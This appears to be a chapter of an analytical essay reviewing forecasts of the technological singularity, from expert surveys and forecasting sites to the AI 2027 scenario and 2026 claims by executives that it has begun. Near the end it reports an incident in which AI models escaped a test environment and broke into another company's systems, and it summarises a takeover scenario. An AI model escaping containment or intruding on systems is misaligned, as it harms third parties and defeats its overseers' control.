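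A second framing effect comes from the way people give a probability. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave probabilities for a fixed set of years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, at about 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, at about 2057. Both methods give points on the same curve, and nobody knows which produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them to get its published date of 2047.

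The question about tasks is more relevant to the singularity than the question about occupations. Designing AI systems is a task, so by the time machines beat people at every task, they must already be better at designing AI, which is the condition Good's argument depends on. The question about occupations mostly measures how long the hardest job to automate will last. If that job is plumbing or nursing, an intelligence explosion could end long before the job is automated.

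Even the question about tasks sets a higher bar than Good did. He needed machines to surpass people in intellectual activities, while HLMI includes physical work and must also be cheaper than human labour. An intelligence explosion could begin before HLMI exists, which is a reason to treat the survey dates as late estimates of its start, if it happens at all. But that doesn't justify ignoring the later date. A transhumanist who quotes only 2047 is choosing the answer he likes, as is a sceptic who quotes only 2116.

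### Whether an explosion would follow

AI Impacts has also asked directly about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read a short version of the argument in two steps:

1. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
2. Within less than five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

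They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. These are the 2016 answers that Grace and colleagues published:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2016, 29% leaned towards the argument and 50% leaned against it. When AI Impacts repeated the question, the median answer was an even chance in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues say this was also the median in 2016, though only just, because the rounded figures split exactly in half between "unlikely" and "about even".

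These answers are weaker evidence against the singularity than they appear. The argument includes a deadline, so a researcher who expected progress to become ten times faster over fifteen years should answer "unlikely" even if she expected the world to be transformed. Two other questions allowed for a slower process. In 2016, respondents gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would within thirty. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI, and 50% within thirty. By 2022, the last figure had risen to 60% and the other three had not changed.

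Most researchers therefore doubt that the change would be sudden, but the median respondent thinks it likely over a generation. Chalmers expected a similar pace, allowing decades at most for each step beyond human-level AI. Yudkowsky's strong claim describes a much faster change, in which machines reach superintelligence soon after they begin improving themselves.

The same figures can be roughly compared with Kurzweil's dates. In the 2024 survey, the chance of HLMI by 2045 was a little over one half. The chance of vastly superhuman AI thirty years after HLMI was only 60%, and HLMI that arrived by 2045 would have had less than twenty years to develop by then. Multiplying the two gives a chance of less than about one third that such AI will exist in 2045, before allowing for Kurzweil's further claim that people will have merged with it. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and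 a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance by 2029, Kurzweil's earlier date, would be much closer to 10%, though his test for that year, a convincing two-hour conversation, is far easier than HLMI.

Interviews provide some of the reasoning missing from the questionnaires. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research, but they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would be. One company scientist said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", because they could not picture the world after a machine had improved itself so quickly.

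Those 25 are not a representative sample of AI researchers, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improving AI or recommendations from earlier participants. Within the group, researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers see unreleased systems and may know something that academics don't, but they also work for businesses whose value depends on the belief that AI will keep improving. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference.

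### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their forecasts with those of the general public.

According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. Experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. But non-experts expected faster progress than experts in a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. The non-experts, 548 online readers of an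 article about a poker-playing program, predicted HLMI by 2039, while AI experts predicted it by 2061 and robotics experts by 2065. These readers were probably keener on AI than the average person, since they had chosen to read about a machine beating poker professionals.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated progress on a mathematical task and overestimated it on a physical one. They thought it would take about 34 years for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Nine years later, as Field and colleagues mention, an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The 2016 respondents also expected that in under six years robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, but in 2023 researchers still placed that in the future.

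By October 2026, some AI researchers thought AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% held this view in a Cybernews poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Another 24% expected AGI within two years, and 19% in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. These answers therefore don't contradict a date of 2042 for machines that beat everyone at everything. The poll was also small, and without a response rate it is impossible to tell whom it represents.

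More respondents thought that recursive self-improvement already existed (26%) than thought AGI did, and only 6% thought superintelligence did. Just over half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at almost 70%. Since about two thirds had said that AGI existed or was at most five years away, at least 19 of the 103 must have said this and also that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Either they expected the breakthrough very soon or they hadn't checked their answers for consistency, like the 2016 respondents who thought machines would be able to do every human task before they could do the respondents' own jobs.

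## What forecasting communities and the public predict

Surveys of AI researchers do not use the word "singularity", but some online communities ask about it directly. Forecasting sites and pollsters have asked participants about AGI and superintelligence. The answers help show whether only transhumanists predict early dates.

### LessWrong and its neighbours

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in 2009. Since then, its readers have taken an irregular census that asks, among other things, by what year they think the singularity will occur. Many readers share transhumanist interests. In 2011, 4% had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and more than half were considering it. But few seem to regard transhumanism as their main community. When the 2022 census let people write in other communities they belonged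 to, only one of the 186 respondents wrote "transhumanism".

*2011 Survey Results* gives the medians for the first two censuses in the table, and *2022 Survey Results* gives the third.

| Census | People who took part | Median year of the singularity | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
| 2022 | 186 | 2043 | 2035 to 2060 |
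| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 |

A few people give absurd answers, so the mean is useless. In 2022 the mean was the year 9476 before the organiser dropped every year that was in the past or had more than four digits.

Most of the change came between 2016 and 2022. In five censuses from 2011 to 2016, a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later, while in 2022 a quarter were 2060 or later. Part of this shift may come from who took the census. One reader's analysis of the 2011 data found that committed members gave earlier dates than casual ones and were less likely to leave the question blank. The 2022 group was small and unusually committed: 40% had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's long series of essays for the site, against 23% in 2011. This probably does not explain the whole shift, since forecasts elsewhere also moved much earlier.

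Respondents answer the question with a number, so a blank could mean either that they think the singularity will never happen or that they skipped the question. In 2022, 51 of the 186 respondents gave no year, about twice as many as skipped a nearby question about global catastrophe. Even if all 51 meant "never", the median for the whole group would be no later than 2060.

The 2011 answers also count against the Maes–Garreau claim. The median respondent was 25 and the median date was 69 years away, when a 25-year-old would be 94, near the end of life or past it. By 2024 the median age was 31 and the singularity was only sixteen years away, when a 31-year-old would be 47. Community members had as much reason to hope for rescue in 2011 as in 2024, so the progress of AI explains the change better than wishful thinking does, though a critic who saw only the 2024 census might suspect wishful thinking.

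An older poll had closer ties to the transhumanist movement. In August 2007, Bruce Klein asked people when they expected AI more intelligent than humans. According to a footnote in Müller and Bostrom, he was then at the Singularity Institute and at Novamente, an AI company. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 888 respondents, apparently futurists, with a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Novamente's founder, the AI researcher and transhumanist Ben Goertzel, has given a range of 2020 to 2100 for the singularity, a prediction that can't be proved wrong this century.

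*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of the participants, and they could answer "never". Their median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a quarter of them put the 90% year at 2250 or later. Even people who chose to attend a weekend conference on the consequences of machine intelligence were therefore far from sure they would live to see it.

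A more recent poll was taken around the end of 2025 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Users chose from 21 answers running from 2026 to "never". *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports a median of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks expert humans do, and 2038.5 for the singularity. It suggests that members who worked on AI may have been more likely to vote and may have given earlier dates than the rest. On LessWrong in 2023, the medians for the same two questions were 2030 and 2040. LessWrong's readers thus expected a much longer gap between expert-level AI and the singularity, ten years rather than three and a half.

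One user objected to predicting the date of AGI at all. He argued that nobody can predict the content of a scientific theory before someone discovers it, and that the date of AGI depends on a theory of intelligence that does not yet exist. He used a random number generator to pick a number of years between 1 and 275, got 133, and asked why his own guess should be any better than 2158. His argument is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges. But he also put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, while his random method implies a chance of about 1 in 27. He evidently thought he knew that larger versions of current systems would not be enough, and that belief is as open to evidence as the beliefs he was criticising.

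### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and be scored for accuracy once the outcomes are known. It publishes a median forecast that gives more weight to recent answers. Two of its most popular questions are about AGI, and each has written rules for deciding when the event has occurred.

The easier question asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do all of the following:

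- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that has since lapsed
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense in which it works out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages
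- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also answer exam questions across dozens of subjects with 90% accuracy overall and at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. With a suitable robot body, it must also follow written instructions to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari.

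In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus, the forecast date for weakly general AI was April 2027. In the site's list of AGI questions from 26 July 2026, it was August 2028, with about 1,800 people forecasting. The date had moved sixteen months later in about eleven months, so the event was further away than before. Critics say this always happens with AI forecasts, and this case fits their claim.

The date moved later even though AI systems improved so much that year, probably in part because of the forecast's rules. Systems have been able to pass the mathematics and common-sense tests for some time, but AI companies have little reason to train their best model on a video game from 1984, and people would have to agree on a substitute for the Loebner Prize. Someone who thinks AI is advancing very fast could still choose a late date because nobody seems likely to run the tests. The forecast is therefore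 a poor measure of how soon its participants expect machines to transform the world.

In July 2026, about 1,900 people forecast a date of October 2032 for the harder question. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, Metaculus's estimates of the time until both weak and strong AGI had fallen from fifty years to five, even where the rules included robotics. Five years from 2025 is about 2030, so the forecast for the harder question also seems to have moved later since then, though by much less than it had fallen before.

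Even the harder question describes something well short of the singularity, because a machine could assemble the model Ferrari and pass every exam but still be unable to design a better machine. The question includes a Turing test similar to the one in Kurzweil's bet, so the October 2032 forecast is some evidence that Metaculus users think his date of 2029 is a little early. The evidence isn't strong, because a system that passed the Turing test in 2029 might need three more years to learn to assemble the car.

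### AI 2027

The most widely discussed dated forecast of recent years is a story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, narrates month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence. Its authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The plot is a detailed version of Good's intelligence explosion:

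1. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than the best human engineers and is cheap enough to run in hundreds of thousands of copies. Research on better AI methods goes about four times as fast as it would with people alone. It doesn't go faster still because experiments need computers as well as programmers.
2. By September, a successor outperforms the best human researchers at AI research as a whole, including deciding what to try. The company now makes a year's worth of such progress every week.
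3. That system helps to design the next one, and by the end of the year machines surpass people at every intellectual task.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, competition with China pushes the company to continue, and the machines eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control. The first ending is hard to read as wishful thinking.

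The authors dated the later steps by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from each stage to the next, then dividing by the speed-up that AI would provide. A step that would take people four years takes one year at a speed-up of four, and less if the speed-up grows along the way. The method's weakness is that the human times are guesses, because nobody has watched people take any of these steps.

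AI 2027 had more data for its first step, the arrival of a superhuman programmer. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that this horizon was doubling every few months. One of AI 2027's two models extended this trend to the horizon it estimated a superhuman programmer would need. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a set of research engineering tests, then added time for the differences between those tests and real work.

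#### The doublings again

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models. He mainly criticized a version of the first model in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation was similar, but in his, each doubling took half as long as the one before.

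The table compares this version with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months:

| Growth still needed in the time horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 29 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 90 months | 40 months |
| About a trillionfold (40 doublings) | 180 months | 44 months |

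In the last column, AI's current capability hardly affects the result. In the last two rows, one system starts a million times further from the goal than the other but reaches it only four or five months later. Titotal argued that a forecast this insensitive to its starting point depends almost entirely on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and that the forecast gave too little evidence for it.

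Lifland, replying for himself and his coauthors, acknowledged and corrected some mistakes in the model but defended its assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last. He argued that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so a machine should also find later doublings easier. He added that a machine able to do any human task, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never produce. He and his coauthors had also given considerable weight to the possibility of steady doublings.

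The reply makes it plausible that the curve will bend upwards at some point. It doesn't establish that the bend has already begun or that 10% is the right figure, and the date depends heavily on both. Titotal had the stronger argument on the arithmetic. His critique shows that this model was a weak reason to believe the dates, but not that they are too early.

#### What the authors expected

AI 2027 takes its title from the year its authors chose as the single most likely one for superintelligence, which is different from a median. The title therefore doesn't mean that they all expected superintelligence that year. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, but still think the event will probably come later because most of the remaining probability is spread over the following decades. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland had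 never expected it as early as the title implied.

Kokotajlo has moved his AGI forecast both earlier and later. In 2018 he thought AGI was about fifty years away, and over the next few years he brought that forward by decades. After *AI 2027* came out he moved his forecast later, and by January 2026 his median was around the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's new model, released in December 2025, put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

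Forecasters should change their dates as evidence comes in, but the forecasts were wide all along. In January 2026, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195, which left a 10% chance that it would come later or never. Lifland's equivalent years were 2028 and 2165. Few people who have heard of *AI 2027* would guess that its lead author's range was so wide.

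Early in 2026 the authors also graded the story against events. They judged that its measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, had advanced in 2025 at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on course. If progress continued at that pace from April 2025, the superintelligence predicted for December 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. This is a crude calculation, because the story depends on progress speeding up and a delay in the first step would delay everything after it. The authors were also grading their own work, as Kurzweil did, although they gave themselves a much lower grade. The scenario's first major milestone, a superhuman programmer in March 2027, is still a few months away.

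A survey by the website AI Digest tested a larger group on the same kind of short-term prediction. At the start of 2025, it asked people to forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and public concern about AI for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the questions were partly meant to track whether the world was moving towards a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which automated research causes a surge in AI's abilities. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

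That is a respectable record for one year, and predictions on this subject rarely produce any record at all. But the forecasters were extending existing trends. They could be right about every benchmark in 2025 and still be wrong about whether automated research will set off an intelligence explosion, because that depends on a feedback loop about which one year of scores provides little evidence.

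### What the public expects

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and AI, has asked Americans similar questions in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Its samples are designed to represent all US adults, not just the readers of a particular website. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the median expectations in 2023 as two years for artificial general intelligence (2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (2028).

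Other groups answered similar questions in the same year:

| Who answered in 2023 | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Artificial general intelligence, undefined | 2025 |
| US adults | Superintelligence, undefined | 2028 |
| LessWrong readers | AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2030 |
| LessWrong readers | Singularity | 2040 |
| AI researchers | Machines that beat people at every task | 2047 |

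Ordinary Americans gave earlier dates than readers of a forum for people who think about the singularity as a hobby. Taken at face value, this would mean that transhumanists and people in related communities predict more cautiously than the general public.

But the survey didn't define its terms, so people unfamiliar with them had to guess what they meant. The median respondent expected general intelligence three years before human-level intelligence, although AGI, as researchers use the term, is at least as hard to achieve. Many people probably took "general" to mean something like "able to chat about most subjects", which ChatGPT could already do. On a marketing page, OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports that about 19% of respondents said these kinds of AI already existed and about 10% said they never would. Those figures are less reliable than the medians because of their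 source, but a large share of "already" answers would fit with people understanding "general" this way.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, the public usually expected less progress than experts did, which seems to show the opposite. But the institute asked about quantities such as AI's share of working hours, which people can estimate from their own jobs. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years and also expects AI to help with a tenth of office work in seven is either inconsistent or not using "superintelligence" as Bostrom does. For most people, a different use of the word seems more likely.

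The two-year AIMS forecast for AGI ended in 2025, but it is hard to test because AGI was left undefined. Someone who counts a fluent chatbot as general intelligence could say the forecast had come true before the survey began, while someone using Metaculus's stricter criteria would say it was wrong. The five-year forecast for superintelligence, which runs to 2028, will be easier to judge because there is more agreement about what that word should mean.

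Whatever the respondents had in mind, most of them expected it soon and wanted the government to ban it. Many transhumanists also expect it soon, but they hope for it. According to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 63% of respondents supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and only 23% trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profit. Concern about AI had also risen significantly since 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

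## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had already happened, unlike people who predict a year for it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". He repeated the claim on 22 July in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

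Neither man defined "singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presents Altman's remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but the passages it quotes don't mention self-improvement. Altman said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be hugely positive.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he also called recent progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". These positions are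 compatible, since a person can think that machines match human intelligence without expecting the runaway improvement that Good described.

The payments company Stripe gave the most exact date, announcing in a letter to investors on 19 August that it had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). Patrick Collison, who founded the company with his brother John, had already opened a conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity" (The Blaze, *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year*, 2026). The Collisons meant that long-run economic trends, such as the rate at which people start companies, had turned sharply upwards, not that a superintelligent machine had come into existence on New Year's Day.

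| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Claim | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January and July | We are in it | Undefined |
| Hassabis | May | We are in its foothills | It is close |
| Altman | July | We are in it | Undefined, but probably gradual change |
| The Collisons | August | It began on 1 January | A break in economic trends |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | October | It began this year | AI is speeding up science |

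### Altman's more guarded essay

Altman had made a similar claim in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that takeoff, the field's term for the moment AI begins to improve itself, had started. But he described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. He also thought the world looked much less weird than it should this close to superintelligence. Fortune (2025) took him to be predicting a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff.

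Altman predicted in the essay that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first prediction has held up. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades.

*SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman" when asked whether the singularity had arrived. He pointed out that Altman had recently said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, Russell is right that Altman's forecast contradicts his announcement.

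Altman avoids the contradiction if he means a gradual transformation that starts while daily life still seems normal. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that people could then treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity had arrived. Nothing in particular would show that it hadn't arrived.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most developed case on 17 October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He printed the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and said the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

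Clark began with a familiar problem in economics. For half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while getting less from each, apparently because new ideas are becoming harder to find. He argued that AI can change this by taking over parts of the work. He said it had already done so in software, and that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Skill with software has also made AI systems better at both attacking and defending computer networks, so he expects progress to keep bringing dangers along with benefits.

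Clark expects science and robotics to follow software. In mathematics, he cites proposed solutions to long-standing problems, and AI supplied the core insight in many of them. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and find candidate drugs, and some largely AI-designed drugs are now in trials. AI systems can also increasingly run laboratory equipment by themselves. He puts most weight on all of these examples coming from the same underlying technology. If he is right, improving one general model could help many sciences at once.

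The increase in code and the candidate drugs are good reasons to expect faster science, but they do not show that a singularity has begun. Ten times as much code does not necessarily bring ten times as much progress, and some of the increase may come from hiring more people. A candidate drug may also fail in clinical trials.

Clark's point that ideas are becoming harder to find also counts against his own argument. Suppose a discovery takes 4% more work every year and the number of researchers stays the same. An AI system that doubles the work each researcher can do would make up for about 18 years of this increase, after which progress would be back at its old pace. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to go on improving faster than ideas get harder to find.

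Clark took his definition from Vinge, but Vinge was describing what would happen once "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Most of Clark's examples involve researchers using AI, which is a weaker condition. Earlier in the year, Clark had placed the stronger condition in the future. According to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, he said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and that he would name 2028 if pressed.

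### Accelerating change and the event horizon

Stripe's use of "singularity" is closest to accelerating change, one of the word's three older meanings. The company told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up American companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups were 50% higher than a year before. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage.

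These changes are large, but they describe only Stripe's customers, and Stripe acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Kahn also cites a broader analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. Better tools could explain this, since they let one person do work that used to require employees.

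A sudden break in the trends would also be hard to reconcile with the strong form of accelerating change, which says that technology follows smooth curves. Kurzweil's curves lead to 2045, and 1 January 2026 is not a special point on them. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said that any moment on an exponential curve can look like the turning point, much as Kelly had said about Kurzweil's "knee".

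Stripe's letter also contains a much bolder idea, a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, which is a little under ten times its present size. Reaching that size would take more than 70 years at 3% annual growth and about 24 years at 10%. Sustained growth of 10% across the whole world would be an economic transformation, but the 41% rise in its own revenue that Stripe reported for the first half of 2026 doesn't show that one is under way.

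The event horizon fits the claims even less well. In its strong form, the idea is that nobody can predict what happens once machines surpass people. Stripe came close to saying this when it told investors that nobody could know with specificity how AI would reshape the world, but the same was true of the web in 1995. The executives also keep making predictions, which they would have little reason to do if they thought they had passed the limit of prediction. Altman is sure that the result will be good, and OpenAI has a research target for March 2028.

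Nick Bostrom offered a subtler version of the black hole comparison. He said that someone who falls into a black hole passes the event horizon without noticing and can never rejoin the rest of the universe, though everything looks the same as before. Humanity might similarly cross into the singularity without knowing it. The analogy is a good reason not to be certain that nothing has happened, but it doesn't support Musk or Altman, because if it holds, they couldn't tell from the inside either.

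### Evidence of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is easier to test for, since it requires AI to be improving AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured its own systems. Shivam reports that Claude, the company's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic also tested how much Claude could speed up the code used to train models. A version called Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person.

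Anthropic also gave a problem in AI safety research to a group of Claude agents, which closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic concluded that its models remain much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. It added that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

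In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the level, but such a steep rise in six months would matter even if the true level were half as high.

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and cheap agents can try projects that nobody would have had time for. But it shows how Claude could lead a quarter of the work without greatly speeding up progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

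Cunningham and colleagues similarly judged that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, *k* is still below 1, so AI can speed up its own development but people still have to drive it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Christiano is more worried than most of the executives, but he too puts the great acceleration in the future.

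Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but thought they still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. He compared them to a brilliant new recruit for whom it is always the first day of work. This limitation would slow self-improvement but need not prevent it. A model that can't learn from last week's experiments could still help design a successor that its developers train on the results, though each round of improvement would have to wait for a new model.

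Some other signs of rapid progress give little evidence of its cause. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, but by 2026 it was releasing a frontier model about every 60 days. Companies decide what counts as a new version, so part of this is marketing. METR's time horizon is a better measure, and it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. But this 180-fold rise could come from more money and chips as well as from AI improving itself.

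Two South African experts interviewed by TechCentral both treat rapid self-improvement as the test of whether the singularity has begun, but they disagree about whether AI has passed it. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, thinks it has because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, doesn't think it has. Anthropic's own figures support Rosman's view, since people were still leading most of the work in August.

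Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejected the claim under each of several definitions of the singularity. For Good's definition, he used a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made about AI 18 months earlier. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, drafting legal briefs without invented cases and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus counts no more than two that current AI can do.

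The list is a fair test of whether a machine is ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but a less useful test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a machine that was superb at designing AI could still start one even if it was bad at writing screenplays. Seth's objection that the singularity has to be "good at everything" has the same weakness.

Marcus's evidence from the job market is weaker. He points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is a good reason to doubt those employers, but none of the three meanings requires mass unemployment. Companies might hire more people during an explosion if there were more to do.

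Of the experts Shivam cites from *Business Insider*, only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He believed that AI had "slipped from our control", citing an incident in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Losing control of a few programs is serious, but the definition Barrat seems to have in mind concerns technological change as a whole. People can also lose control of a system that cannot build a better one.

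### Objections to the word

Other critics mostly accept that AI is advancing quickly but object to the executives calling this the singularity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." More benchmark results won't settle his objection, because he disputes which results would show that the singularity has begun.

Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That was a fair criticism of Musk and Altman in July, but not of Stripe and Clark, who explained later in the year what they meant, though Stripe described the word as fuzzy and perhaps overworked. Even an explicit definition doesn't prevent confusion, because someone who reads that a payments company has entered the singularity will probably think of superintelligent machines and may not reach the sentence about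 new firms.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to comparing humans and machines at all. According to The Week, they argue that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a strong argument against naming a day when machines overtook humanity. Good's reasoning still holds, at least in part, because it requires only that machines surpass people at designing better machines and keep improving at it.

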